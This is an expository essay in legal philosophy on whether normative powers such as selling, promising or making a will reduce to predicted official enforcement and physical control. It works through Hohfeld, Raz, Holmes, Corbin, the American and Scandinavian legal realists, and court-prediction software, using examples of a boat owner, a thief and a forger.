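# Whether normative powers reduce to predicted enforcement and physical control

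## What a normative power is, and what reducing it would mean

A normative power is the ability to change someone's rights, duties or permissions by an act that counts as making that change. People exercise such powers when they sign a will, accept an offer, marry or sell a boat. Judges exercise them in giving judgment, and legislators in passing a statute. Where the law confers the ability, lawyers call it a legal power. For well over a century legal philosophers have disagreed about what this ability amounts to. Some hold that a claim that someone has the power to sell is really a claim about what courts, police and registry clerks will do after the sale, and about the force they can call on. Others think this leaves out what makes it a power. The dispute also bears on the newer, more technical question of whether a number for an agent's power, computed from which future states of the world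 its actions can bring about, would measure an ability of this kind.

Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, traces the term "normative power" to a 1972 exchange between the legal philosophers Joseph Raz and Neil MacCormick, in which Raz generalised the lawyers' older notion of a legal power. The general notion applies easily to other practices that run on rules. In one of Murphy's examples, a university's conduct rules let the dean suspend students who protest in the library. The dean has that power even if a faculty committee would have been a better choice. Philosophers also disagree about whether people have moral powers that rest on no social rule (Murphy thinks not), but we can set that dispute aside because the reductive claim concerns powers that rest on rules backed by officials.

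### Power and liability

The standard vocabulary comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complained that lawyers tried to fit every legal relation into "rights" and "duties", and he proposed eight positions instead. Each position has a correlative, which someone else holds, and an opposite, which it rules out.

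| If one person has a… | the other person has a… | and the first person does not have a… |
|---|---|---|
| right | duty | no-right |
| privilege | no-right | duty |
| power | liability | disability |
| immunity | disability | liability |

A privilege is what people ordinarily call a permission, meaning that the holder has no duty to refrain. The third row, power and liability, is the one that matters here. Legal relations sometimes change through events that nobody controls, and sometimes through facts that a person can bring about at will. In the second case, Hohfeld (1919) writes in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions*, the person whose "volitional control is paramount" has the power to make the change. The person whose rights or duties the act will alter has a liability.

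The word "liability" misleads, since a liability in this sense involves no debt or fault and is often pleasant to have. In *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences*, Kramer gives the example that a person with a rich and generous cousin is liable to receive gifts. Hohfeld's favourite example was the innkeeper, who he thought has only a liability until a traveller creates a duty to serve by turning up and offering payment. Other writers were mistaken, in his view, to say that an innkeeper has a standing duty to serve the whole public.

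A power can be worth money before anyone uses it. Suppose A writes to B offering to sell land worth fifteen thousand dollars for ten thousand. B can now bind them both to the sale by mailing an acceptance, and Hohfeld valued that power at about five thousand dollars.

This definition is too wide. A person who commits an assault changes her legal position by a voluntary act, and so does a person who moves house, but neither has exercised a legal power in any sense a lawyer would recognise. Kramer notes that on Hohfeld's wording criminals exercise powers whenever they break the law, because they make themselves liable to arrest. Raz, as Murphy reports, narrows the definition by considering why the law gives an act its effect. On his account, an act exercises a legal power only if one of the law's reasons for recognising the change is that, once acts of that type have this legal result, people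 can be expected as a rule to do them only if they want that result. Signing a will meets this condition, but hitting someone does not, because the attacker becomes liable to arrest whether or not she wants to. This report uses the narrower sense from here on.

### The owner, the thief and the forger

Suppose a thief has taken a woman's boat and moored it up the coast. She can still sell it. Once she signs a deed of sale and the buyer pays, the buyer has the right to the boat, and the thief is now wronging the buyer, even though the boat has not moved. Hohfeld made the same point with a watch. To "transfer" it may mean to hand it over, but more usually means to pass on a legal interest without any delivery. In his view, "power" is likewise a word that lawyers borrowed from the physical world, and it carries the wrong associations.

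The thief has physical ability, meaning that he can bring things about whether or not any rule authorises them. He can sail the boat, repaint it or sink it. He can also take a stranger's cash and hand over the keys, but he cannot sell the boat, because the stranger does not become its owner. Lawyers call this rule *nemo dat quod non habet*, which *Nemo dat and theft* (Thomas 2025) translates as "you cannot give what you have not got". American sales law has the same rule, and LibreTexts' *Title from Nonowners* adds that an owner need not keep possession of her goods to remain their owner, since otherwise nobody could leave a car with a mechanic without losing ownership of it.

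The rule has exceptions. Hart (1972), in *Bentham on Legal Powers*, observes that in most legal systems even a thief can in certain circumstances pass good title, and commits an offence in doing so. A statute quoted in a decision of the Nova Scotia Courts covers a seller who still has the goods and sells them again to someone who doesn't know of the earlier sale. The second sale takes effect as if the owner had authorised it. The harbour in this example has no such exceptions, but they show that having the power to do something is different from being permitted to do it, since the seller's second sale takes effect even though he was not permitted to make it.

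Legal power and permission can each exist without the other. Hohfeld imagines a landowner who has promised Y never to sell to Z. As against Y, he has no privilege of selling to Z, but he still has the power to do so. If he sells, the land passes to Z and he owes Y for the breach. Conversely, Hart points out that a person with no power over some property may fill in all the standard forms without breaking any law. Nobody punishes him, but the result is a nullity and the title does not change.

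A forger draws up a deed in a boat owner's name, with himself as the buyer, and the harbour office believes it. The clerk enters him in the register, sends him the mooring bills and turns the real owner away. Assume that the register merely records who owns what, and that a forged deed is void. The forger has then changed how officials behave without changing who owns the boat. He lacks the power to transfer it, but he has the unusual physical ability to make officials act as though somebody had exercised that power.

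It is hard to say how his deed differs from the owner's without begging the question. Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, reports Raz's answer that a power produces its change "normatively" and not "causally". Pruss suggests how this could be so. Uttering a promise is a natural act, but in the right setting the utterance is part of what being bound consists in, rather than a cause of it. Hart makes a similar distinction about the words in a deed. They may well cause people to do things later, but their legal effect is that certain later acts will be in order or out of order, as the performance or breach of a duty. The owner's signature therefore causes the clerk to pick up his pen, and it also makes it wrong for her to take the boat back. A reductionist holds that this wrongness is nothing more than what the clerk, the court and the police do.

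### Three strengths of the reductive claim

Reduction, in this dispute, is the claim that facts about normative powers are nothing over and above facts about official behaviour and force. People drawn to it may mean any of three things, and each takes quite different evidence to refute.

The strongest version of the reduction is a claim about meaning. It holds that "She has the power to sell the boat" means that if she signs, courts and officers will from then on treat the buyer as the owner, and will recover the boat from a thief when the buyer asks them to. If so, "the deed is a forgery and therefore void, though no court will ever find out" ought to sound like a contradiction. To most people it sounds like a coherent description of an owner's bad luck.

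A more careful reductionist makes a claim about what powers are instead of what words mean. People talked about water for thousands of years without meaning H₂O, even though water was always H₂O. In the same way, powers might consist in facts about enforcement, whatever speakers have in mind when they mention them. This constitution claim implies that two societies exactly alike in what their officials do, would do and can force others to do could not differ in who has the power to sell which boat. It is hard to find a counterexample that both sides will accept, partly because the reductionist can keep adding to what "would do" covers.

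The most modest version, the tracking claim, is that powers vary with enforcement closely enough for one to stand in for the other. It leaves open what powers are. The length of a mercury column stands in for temperature in the same way, although temperature is not a length. A thermometer needs a regular connection over the range in which people use it, but it can be slightly off and still be useful.

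The meaning claim implies the constitution claim, which implies the tracking claim, at least if the stand-in covers everything that officials do and would do. The reverse implications do not hold. This matters for the question about measurement because a measure needs only the tracking claim, whereas most of the philosophical objections target the meaning or constitution claim. Hart's remark about operative words is an example. Suppose he is right that the legal effect of a deed is a matter of later acts being in or out of order, and that no list of later events captures it. The deed may still very regularly cause the sheriff to fetch the boat, in which case someone could still detect powers by watching sheriffs.

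Forgery is a problem for the claim that normative powers track predicted enforcement. At the harbour office, a forged deed and a genuine one lead to the same entry, the same bills and the same treatment at the counter, even though the forger lacks the power that the genuine signer has. A defender of the claim can extend the period of observation until a court strikes out the entry, or can count what officials would do if they knew who had signed the deed. The first reply fails if nobody ever discovers the forgery. The second is better, but it requires knowing which facts would change the officials' behaviour, and the quickest way to learn that is usually to look up the rules on valid deeds.

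Another difference is that the owner either has the power to sell or lacks it, while enforcement comes in degrees. If the coast is long and the police are few, her buyer may have only one chance in ten of ever getting the boat, and will pay less for it. Her legal power is just as great, but a stand-in based on likely enforcement would record it as slight. Only evidence about actual legal systems can show how often such gaps occur and how large they are.

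The idea that law reduces to the prospect of force is older than any of these distinctions. Its classic form is the command theory of Jeremy Bentham and his follower John Austin. Austin, in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), defined a command as the expression of a wish by someone able and willing to inflict an evil on those who disregard it. To have a duty is to be exposed to that evil, and "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil" is enough. Laws properly so called are general commands, and positive law consists of those that come from a sovereign, a person or body whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. Green (2009), in *Legal Positivism*, says the theory identifies the existence of a legal system with patterns of command and obedience. Selling a boat fits this theory awkwardly, since the seller neither commands nor threatens anyone.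 Bentham saw the difficulty and, on Hart's reading, answered that the sovereign forbids everybody except the owner to meddle with the boat, leaving the owner's name blank, and the sale fills in the blank. Tusseau, in *Positivist Jurisprudents Confronted*, finds no comparable analysis of powers in Austin. Austin did, however, treat the nullity of a defective will or contract as a kind of sanction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin*. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes inherited the command theory and altered it in 1897, keeping the chance of an evil but replacing the sovereign's wish with a prediction of what the courts will do.

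## Law as prediction, from Holmes to the American realists (1897 to 1940)

Holmes was a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts when he delivered *The Path of the Law* (1897) as a speech at the opening of a law school building in Boston. He told the students that people pay lawyers because judges command the force of the state, and anyone with something to lose wants to know when he is likely to run into it. He concluded that the object of legal study is prediction, and that lawyers predict from statutes and law reports. He used this idea to test what belongs in a lawyer's account of a case. A lawyer doesn't mention that his client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because he foresees that the state will act the same way whatever the client wore.

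Holmes held that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that if a man does or omits certain things, a court will make him suffer for it. He added briefly that the same is true of legal rights. He thought other theorists got the order wrong by treating a duty as something that exists on its own, with penalties added afterwards. He also saw no need for Austin's sovereign, because his students could believe that all law comes from a sovereign, or that it is the voice of the Zeitgeist, and they would still have to work out what the courts would do.

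To keep morality out, Holmes asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" does, who cares only about its material consequences for himself. Such a man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount on the same conduct, unless the law attaches a further consequence to one of them. Holmes's harder example concerned property. Under the mill acts, a mill owner could flood a neighbour's land and pay for it. Someone who wrongfully takes another person's goods and can't return them also pays only the value a jury puts on them. Holmes could think of only two further legal consequences of calling one taking right and the other wrong, both minor. A contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful, and a wrongdoer who has paid all the damages can't make his partners share the cost. So if the thief in the harbour sinks the boat and pays for it, then (leaving the criminal law aside,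 as Holmes did) he is in roughly the same legal position as the harbour authority would be after a compulsory purchase.

Holmes treated contracts in the same way. The duty to keep a contract, he wrote, means that you must pay damages if you don't keep it, "and nothing else". He claimed the support of the seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke, who objected when a court tried to force a man to grant a lease he had promised. Coke said the man had meant to keep a choice between granting the lease and paying damages. Holmes admitted that it makes sense to speak of a duty to perform when a court orders someone to do so and jails him if he refuses, but he thought such cases too few to build a theory on.

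This perform-or-pay reading does badly by Holmes's own test. Luban points out in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (1997) that many of the largest punitive damages awards aimed to take away exactly the profit the defendants had hoped to make by paying instead of obeying. To predict those awards, a person would need to predict that the courts regard a calculated breach as wrong.

Holmes came close to a claim about legislative power when he discussed an unenforceable statute. He recalled hearing the naturalist Louis Agassiz say that a German population would rise up if you added two cents to the price of a glass of beer. Holmes said a statute that did so would be "empty words" because nobody could enforce it, whether it was right or wrong. Most lawyers would call such a statute valid but useless, provided the legislature had passed it in due form. For Holmes, it would not change anyone's duties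 at all, which means that a legislature can make law only as far as people will tolerate it.

Powers otherwise hardly appear in the essay. Holmes's client wants to stay out of court, whereas the boat owner wants to know how to get the courts to side with her buyer. Holmes comes closest to that sort of advice in his account of how people make contracts. Suppose two people sign a contract for a lecture without naming a date. One thinks the lecture is due within a week, and the other thinks it is due whenever he is ready. The court holds both to a reasonable time, which neither had in mind. Holmes concluded that a contract depends on the agreement of "two sets of external signs", that is, on the parties' having said the same thing and not on their having meant the same thing. When the acceptance comes by letter, the contract exists on delivery, even if a third person snatches the letter away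 before anyone reads it.

External signs suit the reduction because courts can observe and respond to them, and a predictor doesn't need to know what anyone was thinking. But a forged deed can have every outward sign of a sale except that the owner didn't make it, so "external signs" must include who made the marks as well as how they look.

### Is the bad man a definition or a teaching device?

Readers still disagree about how seriously to take the bad man. Perry, in *Holmes versus Hart* (2000), treats Holmes as a theorist and finds six main theoretical propositions in the essay, among them that law is properly characterised through predictions about court-ordered force, and that the bad man's point of view is the proper one for characterising it. According to Strasser, in *Holmes on Law and Morality* (2006), Perry thinks the best overall reading makes the bad man a Hobbesian figure, a model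 of what human beings are like in general. If so, the bad man is part of what law is, and legal duties are whatever such a person has to reckon with.

Luban thinks the bad man plays a smaller part in the argument, mostly as a rhetorical device. He makes vivid some claims about private law, chiefly that "keep your contracts" really means "keep your contracts or pay". But Holmes describes him as much worse than this purpose requires. The man in the essay asks his lawyer what a court would do to him if his conduct came before it, and then he obeys or pays. Someone who cared only about material consequences would also ask how likely anyone is to take him to court. His tax lawyer would begin by telling him that the authorities audited only two percent of returns (the figure is from the 1990s). If he ran a factory, he would want to know that inspectors reached fewer than four percent of workplaces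 a year. Luban objects that this confuses advice about what the law requires with advice about how to break it without getting caught.

Strasser also notices that the bad man never considers whether he might escape detection, whether he could bribe or blackmail the judge, or whether customers might avoid a man with a conviction. But Strasser thinks Holmes left these things out on purpose, because isolating what the law contributes to someone's reasons for behaving well requires setting aside his conscience and his neighbours' opinion. Jimenez (2011), in *Finding the Good in Holmes's Bad Man*, goes further and argues that Holmes separated law from morality in analysis so that people could later bring them back together on clearer terms.

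The device reading fits the essay better. A portrait of human self-interest should include the chance of getting away with breaking the law, and Perry himself concedes, as Strasser reports, that Holmes never discusses a realistic calculus of self-interest. This doesn't refute the reduction, because the claim that law consists of predictions doesn't depend on the bad man. Luban shows that neither implies the other. Law might consist of predictions about courts even if everybody had a moral duty to obey it, and it might matter only for its material consequences without consisting of such predictions, since courts don't control those consequences.

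The last point is a serious problem for Holmes. A plaintiff who wins in small-claims court may still struggle to collect from an unwilling defendant. Luban says that if the sheriff doesn't bother to enforce the court's order, it is a nullity from the bad man's point of view. So the predictor has to consider what the judge will do, then what the sheriff and the police will do, and then whether citizens will tolerate them. Luban sees no reason to stop at any point in this sequence.

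In the harbour example, the reductionist has to decide whether the owner's power to sell consists in what the judge would order or in what would happen to the boat. Lawyers are good at predicting orders, but an order is only more words unless somebody acts on it. Defining the power by what would happen to the boat brings in the physical force that made the theory attractive, but it also makes the owner's power to sell depend partly on whether the fishermen up the coast would help the thief hide the boat.

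### Corbin extends prediction to powers

As Andrews explains in *Hohfeld's Arc*, Hohfeld defined none of his eight terms and relied on examples from decided cases. Arthur Corbin, his colleague at Yale, wrote the formal definitions. In *Legal Analysis and Terminology* (1919), Corbin wrote that A has a power in relation to B when A's "own voluntary act will cause new legal relations" between A and B, or between B and someone else. Following Holmes, he held that to say a legal relation exists is to predict what society, through its courts and other officials, will do or not do for one person and against another.

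Put these together and a power turns out to be an ability to change which predictions are true. Corbin didn't use symbols, but his idea is easy to write as a condition on official responses. Let *a* be an act, such as the owner's signing the deed. Let *t* be a later event that brings officials in, such as the buyer's suing the thief, and let *r* be a response, such as an order to hand the boat to the buyer. Then someone has a power if there are some *t* and *r* for which

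**officials would do *r* if *t* happened after *a*, and would not do *r* if *t* happened without *a*.**

Since nobody predicts courts with certainty, a more realistic version uses probabilities and asks how large the difference is:

**P(*r* if *a* and *t*) − P(*r* if *t* without *a*)**

Both halves concern what officials *would* do, so it isn't enough that the act and the response tend to occur together. Officials may often close the harbour soon after a fisherman complains about his knee, but if the weather causes both, his complaint doesn't make them close it.

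Applied to the owner's sale, the condition comes out as it should. The thief has the boat throughout.

| What happens next | If the owner has signed | If she has not |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer sues the thief for the boat | The court orders the thief to hand it to the buyer | The court dismisses the claim |
| The former owner sues the thief for the boat | The court dismisses the claim | The court orders the thief to return it to her |
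| She takes the boat back herself and keeps it | The court makes her answer to the buyer | The buyer has no case |
| The buyer's creditors ask the sheriff to seize the boat | The sheriff may seize it | The sheriff refuses |

One signature changes every row. A single response would have satisfied the condition, but people use "selling a boat" to mean all of these changes together.

The size of the difference depends on whether *r* is the court's order or the buyer's actually getting the boat. Suppose courts order the boat handed to the buyer 95 times in 100 when the owner has signed, and 5 times in 100, by mistake, when she hasn't. If *r* is the order, the difference is 0.90. Now suppose the sheriff finds the boat after only one order in ten. If *r* is the buyer's getting the boat, the two chances fall to 0.095 and 0.005, and the difference is 0.09.

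Andrews has also tried to connect Hohfeld's positions with probability. He arranges all eight along a bell curve, with rights and duties at the end where an event is nearly certain and powers nearer the middle, where it may or may not happen. One of his examples of a power is a call option, which lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price and which she may or may not use. But she doesn't gain more power by becoming more likely to use the option, just as the boat owner doesn't gain more power to sell by becoming more likely to sell. The condition drawn from Corbin includes only the chance that a court will back her if she uses the option, which for an ordinary option is close to certain.

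### Assault, bribery and the forged deed

The condition also admits people who don't seem to have the power in question, such as the thief. If he takes a stranger's money for the boat, the stranger can now sue him to get the money back, so the thief has changed an official response. The condition is easy to repair by specifying which responses matter. A power to transfer the boat has to change who can get a court to award the boat, and the thief's act changes only who can get a court to make him pay.

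Assault is harder to exclude from the exercises of legal power. When A hits B, B gets a right to damages, and Corbin accepted that A had exercised a legal power. Specifying the official response doesn't distinguish assault from contract, because a court may order A to pay B a thousand dollars after a blow or after a broken promise, and the sheriff collects it in the same way. Holmes had already treated the two alike. He wrote of people who "commit a contract" as others commit a tort, and said that they too must pay unless the promised event happens. On the narrower definition of a power that Raz later gave, the two acts differ in the law's reason for giving them their effect. A reductionist can't easily use that distinction, since two courts might do the same things for different reasons.

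Corbin could accept that assault counts as a legal power, since little depends on whether lawyers call it one. Bribery is a harder case. Suppose a man with no claim to a boat bribes the judge, and the court declares him the owner when it would otherwise have sent him away. He has changed the official responses that make up a transfer on the predictive view, yet almost nobody would say that he had a legal power to acquire the boat by bribery. A forger changes those responses in much the same way if the court believes his document is genuine.

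A reductionist who counted only the responses of officials doing their job properly would be arguing in a circle. A judge does her job properly when she decides according to the rules on deeds and evidence, and the reduction was meant to explain those rules through her behaviour. Predicting that a higher court will step in doesn't help if a bribe stays secret, just as it doesn't help if a forgery is never discovered.

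He can also accept the result. In a harbour where money determines who gets boats, paying the judge is one way to acquire a boat, and any lawyer who kept this from a client would be giving bad advice. This position is consistent and has some merit. But the original owner loses her grievance. She wants to say that the judge gave away her boat, but under this theory she can say only that somebody outbid her.

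### The testator who cannot sign

Corbin distinguished legal power from physical power. His example was a testator, a man making his will, who is too weak to sign his name. Corbin held that the man still has the legal power to make a will and lacks only the physical power to use it. Defining legal power by how officials would respond gives the same result. Even though the man can't lift the pen, the court would give his house to his niece if he signed, and the house will go to his son if he doesn't.

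This is sensible, but it concedes more than it seems to. Corbin thought of a power as the ability to change which predictions are true, and the dying man can't change any of them. All that remains of his power is how officials would respond to something he can't do. Holmes had offered predictions that events would confirm or refute, but no event will test this one, because the man will never perform the act it depends on.

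The reductionist can fairly reply that sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if nobody ever wets it. Officials can likewise have a settled disposition to honour signed wills, whether or not this man signs his. So the concession doesn't refute the constitution claim, but it does mean that powers would have to consist in what officials are disposed to do rather than in what they actually do. As with the undiscovered forgery, the quickest way to learn what officials would do is to look up the rules.

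The example also separates a legal power from what its holder can bring about. A list of everything the man could still make happen from his bed would not include a new will. It would if the statute allowed another person to sign for him in his presence and at his direction, as many statutes do, because then he would only need to nod. His muscles are equally weak in both cases, so whether his weakness stops him depends on which movements the legislature accepts as making a will.

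### Llewellyn, Frank and Cohen

In the 1920s and 1930s a loose group of American lawyers, soon known as the legal realists, used the idea of law as prediction to criticize the textbooks. They thought the formal rules in judges' opinions often explained very little about who won. They agreed on less than their critics supposed, and they disagreed about what lawyers should predict.

Karl Llewellyn, who taught at Columbia, widened the focus from judges to officials in general. In *The Bramble Bush* (1930), his lectures to new law students, he said that what officials do about disputes "is, to my mind, the law itself". This wider focus helps with the harbour, where most owners deal with a clerk and never meet a judge. Llewellyn held that rules matter to a lawyer so far as they help him see or predict what judges will do. But according to *Eyes Scratched In*, a later essay on the book, he never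 thought that judges could do without rules.

Llewellyn also held, according to a review on the law site Jotwell, that something is a rule of law if it regularly determines what judges and other officials decide, even if it fails those officials' own stated tests for what counts as law. This distinguishes between kinds of bribery better than the bare condition does. One secret payment to one judge isn't a regularity, so it creates no rule. But if every clerk on the coast ignores deeds that arrive without a banknote folded inside, then by this test the banknote is as much a requirement of a valid sale as the signature is. Some readers will reject Llewellyn's view for this reason, while others will think it accurately describes how property changes hands in corrupt places.

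A theory that predicts what officials will do must also identify the officials. A person ordinarily becomes a judge when someone uses a legal power to appoint her, so it would be circular to explain legal powers by predicting what judges will do if those powers are also needed to identify the judges. Llewellyn's definition of "authority" in *The Normative, the Legal, and the Law-Jobs* (1940) avoids this circularity. It covers only the situation in which Jones says "Go" and Smith goes. An observer could then identify judges by watching whom the bailiffs obey, but the same method might also pick out a gangster whose followers obey him.

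In the same article, however, Llewellyn does not reduce rules to behaviour. A rule of law, he writes, is "not behavior, but a formulation with meaning and authority", and only using, applying or construing it is behaviour. He also insists on distinguishing "you must, or else" from "you should, really". He chose to study what people do with rules and left others to say what a rule is.

Jerome Frank, a practising lawyer and later a federal judge, applied the idea of law as prediction to individual cases. In *Law and the Modern Mind*, first published in 1930, Frank (1949) retells a real dispute with invented names. The Jones family owned a taxi company in Kentucky and had a contract with a railroad for the exclusive right to pick up passengers at the station. A rival company ignored the contract. Kentucky's courts regarded such contracts as unlawful monopolies, but the Joneses' lawyer thought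 the federal courts would uphold this one. Those courts would hear the case only if the parties came from different states, so the Joneses set up a new company in Tennessee, transferred everything to it, had the railroad sign a new contract with it, and dissolved the old company. They sued in federal court and won at every level, including the Supreme Court, where the vote was six to three, with Holmes among the dissenters.

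The case illustrates Corbin's idea well. The cabs stood at the same station, in front of the same passengers, but some signatures on company papers had changed what a court would order the rival to do. The lawyer worked this out by knowing the rule on suits between citizens of different states and seeing how to satisfy it, not by watching judges for a pattern.

Frank concluded from the case that the law, for any particular person and set of facts, is either an actual decision or a guess about a future one. He wrote that talk of rights existing before the decision is mere verbiage. This goes further than Holmes or Corbin. If Frank is right, there was no fact about whether the Joneses had the power to make a binding contract until the Supreme Court ruled, only better and worse guesses. The owner whose buyer sails away contented also exercised only a probable power, as do nearly all sellers,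 because their sales never reach a court.

Frank chose to argue against the Harvard professor Joseph Beale, who held that the law is distinct from what a court decides. When the Kentucky courts and the federal courts gave opposite answers about Kentucky law, Beale said that at least one of them had made a mistake. Frank found this absurd because each decision was final for the people it bound, and he is persuasive that Beale's distinction gives little comfort to someone who has just lost. But Frank's view, unlike Beale's, doesn't allow him to say that a court got the law wrong, which is what the owner of the boat will want to say if a court believes the forger and awards it to him.

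Frank later gave up his definition. In a preface to the 1949 printing he called it a serious blunder and said that he had stopped using the word "law" where he could avoid it. But he still believed that most trials are unpredictable. He contrasted "rule skeptics" such as Llewellyn, who hoped to predict better by finding the real rules behind the official ones, with "fact skeptics" such as himself. However clear the rule, a trial judge or jury has to decide which witnesses to believe. Witnesses misremember or lie, and a juror may dislike red-haired women or men with deep voices without knowing it. The rule that a forged deed is void is clear, for example, but the owner's case may still depend on whether her handwriting expert seems nervous on the stand.

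Felix Cohen, a philosopher as well as a lawyer, was more interested in how legal words work. The blog post *A Lovely Little Legal Realist Rant* reprints the opening of his *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach* (1935), in which a German jurist dreams that he has died and gone to a heaven for legal theorists. There he finds the concepts of property, possession and good faith, free from any contact with human life. Cohen thought that lawyers often reason as if concepts existed apart from human life in this way. Their explanations are circular, because they explain a decision by a concept that they define by such decisions. For example, saying that an owner had the power to sell does not explain why a court upholds her sale if having the power only means that courts uphold her sales. Cohen proposed treating a legal concept as having no nature beyond its effects and its relations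 to other things.

Cohen also saw a limit to the prediction theory. In 1937, as Luban notes, he remarked that a judge who raises a question of law while writing an opinion is not trying to predict her own behaviour. The difficulty, as Luban explains it, is that she could not predict wrongly, since whatever she decided would come true. Hart later emphasised this objection. Luban thinks it does not apply to Holmes, whose judges predict how future judges will develop the law and can get that wrong. Even so, a judge with the owner's deed in front of her wants to know whether it is valid, and it is odd to tell her to find out by guessing what her successors will think.

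### Forecasting courts by computer

Holmes hoped that lawyers would make their prophecies more precise, and researchers have since used computers to predict decisions. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) described a program that forecast each decision using only information available beforehand. It correctly predicted 70.2 percent of about 28,000 case outcomes between 1816 and 2015, and 71.9 percent of about 240,000 votes by individual justices. The program used coded features of each case and justice, such as the court the case came from and the kind of issue it raised, and did no legal reasoning.

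Many later programs use the text of the cases themselves, and some of their scores look much better. Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers in the field and concluded that only about 7 percent of them actually predict court decisions. A common fault is to give the program text that judges wrote after deciding the case, including their own account of the facts. Such a program avoids what Frank considered the hard part of prediction, which was guessing which facts a trial court would find. He thought that able lawyers could usually guess what an appeal court would do once the facts were settled.

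Programs will improve, so suppose that one of them never gets a case wrong. In the harbour with the corrupt judge, it uses bank records to predict who will win. The owner could believe its forecast and still insist that the boat is hers. Someone who thinks that ownership consists in what courts do will say that she is confused, while someone who disagrees will say that the court is about to rob her. Both expect the same verdict, so the program's accuracy doesn't support either view. The same is true in a harbour with honest judges, where the program succeeds because the judges follow the rules on deeds, as a believer in rules would expect.

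Such a program could support only the more modest tracking claim, and even that would take more than a record of correct forecasts. To detect a power, one has to compare what officials would do if the owner signed with what they would do if she didn't, and every decided case shows only one of the two. The cases also come from the small share of sales that somebody disputed. When a buyer pays for a boat and nobody disputes the sale, the owner has used her power, but there is no judgment for a program to learn from.

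## The Scandinavian realists on rights and powers as words (1920s to 1959)

The Swedish philosopher Axel Hägerström thought that a statement such as "she has the power to sell the boat" wasn't about anything, whereas Holmes and his American followers thought it was about courts. Hägerström and the Danish jurist Alf Ross founded Scandinavian legal realism. *The Philosophy of Scandinavian Legal Realism* (Bjarup 2005) says they wanted to rid legal thinking of metaphysics. Bjarup argues that Hägerström nevertheless had a metaphysical view, in which the world in time and space consists of causal regularities between things and events and contains no values. On this view, legal powers would have to exist in that world, and Hägerström found none there.

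The boat example shows why it is hard to identify a right with a fact. The owner's right can't be her possession of the boat, because the thief has it. It can't be her prospect of winning a lawsuit either, because if her papers burn and her witnesses die, she will probably lose, but her friends will still say the boat was hers. MacCormack (1970) reports in *Scandinavian Realism* that Hägerström thought every attempt to identify rights with facts fails in some such way. Yet people talk about rights as if they were real, so Hägerström concluded that people must be referring to supernatural powers and bonds.

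Hägerström had two explanations for this belief. One came from Roman law. He thought the Romans believed that the right ritual could set magical powers to work, so that a man who transferred property by the formal act of *mancipatio* gave the other man a magical power over it. He thought this belief had survived in disguise. The other explanation was psychological. Living in a society gives people feelings of power and restriction, which they express by saying "I have a right" or "I have a duty". Because these sentences look like descriptions, people come to think the sentences describe something. MacCormack finds the two explanations hard to reconcile, though both make the belief an illusion.

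Hägerström thought that legal powers don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance that earlier chemists believed escaped from burning things, doesn't exist. A reduction would instead treat legal powers as real and explain them as something else, such as predicted enforcement. Hägerström agreed with Holmes's opponents that the idea of owning a boat includes more than being likely to win a lawsuit over it, but he thought the extra part was imaginary.

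His follower Vilhelm Lundstedt argued that an owner feels she has a right because courts consistently protect people in her position. He thought lawyers reversed cause and effect when they said that courts protect her because she has a right. He wanted them to stop using the word "right" altogether, although he admitted that they couldn't manage without it.

### Olivecrona's hollow words

Karl Olivecrona, another Swedish follower of Hägerström, was more interested in how people use such words. In *Law as Fact* (1939) he called a right "a fictitious power, an ideal or imaginary power". He therefore had to explain how words about an imaginary power can lead to a boat changing hands.

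Olivecrona's explanation starts with habit. People grow up respecting the constitution, and they obey whatever comes out of its procedures, mostly without thinking about it. Olivecrona called legal rules "independent imperatives" because they work like commands although nobody in particular is commanding. The binding force of law, he wrote, "is a reality merely as an idea in human minds". In *Legislation*, Spaak (2014) describes the theory as holding that legislation matters because it can cause behaviour, which it does by suggestion. Organised force backs up the habit, since courts and police act regularly enough that few people test them.

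Olivecrona explained a sale or a wedding in the same way. He took the idea of a performative, an utterance that people use to bring something about instead of describing it, from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (not the John Austin of the command theory). When a couple say "I do", their words lead other people to treat them differently, and Olivecrona held that the new marriage consists of these reactions. When the owner of a boat signs a deed of sale, the buyer feels free to board it, the neighbours feel that they should leave it alone, and the clerk writes a new name in his book. Olivecrona called "right" a hollow word and compared it to "pound" or "dollar". He thought that the word "pound" names no object, though people use it to conduct all their trade.

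The forger is a good test of this. Olivecrona observed that a claim to own something influences people only if they suppose that the speaker acquired it in one of the recognised ways. The forger needs them only to suppose it, so if the reality of a sale is the reaction to it, his sale is as real as a genuine one until somebody finds out. Olivecrona can still fault the forger's claim, because he thought that statements about rights also carry information. Someone who hears "this boat is mine" can infer that the speaker bought it, inherited it or got it in some similar way, and when the speaker is the forger, that inference is false. The fault therefore lies in what happened earlier, which people's present reactions don't reveal.

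MacCormack objects that the effect of a statement on its hearers isn't its meaning. This seems right, because someone who has bought forty boats may feel nothing when she signs for the next one, and the clerk may be thinking about something else, but both understand what "she owns it" means.

### Ross's islanders

Ross thought that words like "ownership" were useful for a simpler reason. In *Tû-Tû*, which he published in Danish in 1951 and in English in 1957, he described an imaginary tribe on a South Pacific island. (In the English version the names of the tribe and the islands are "fiction" and "illusion" spelled backwards.) The tribe believes that a man who eats the chief's food or kills a totem animal becomes *tû-tû*, a dangerous condition that threatens everyone. They have two rules:

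1. If someone has eaten the chief's food, he is *tû-tû*.
2. If someone is *tû-tû*, he must undergo purification.

Together these imply that someone who has eaten the chief's food must undergo purification. This rule is clear and involves no magic, and it follows even if *tû-tû* means nothing.

Ross then admitted that he was writing about lawyers. They say that a loan creates a claim, and that whoever has a claim must be paid on the due date. They could just as well say that a borrower must repay on the due date. The word "ownership" likewise links the facts that create it to the consequences that follow from it. Ross held that a contract of sale brings nothing into being between the two parties, and means only that a judge will now take the contract into account and decide for the buyer if he sues for the thing.

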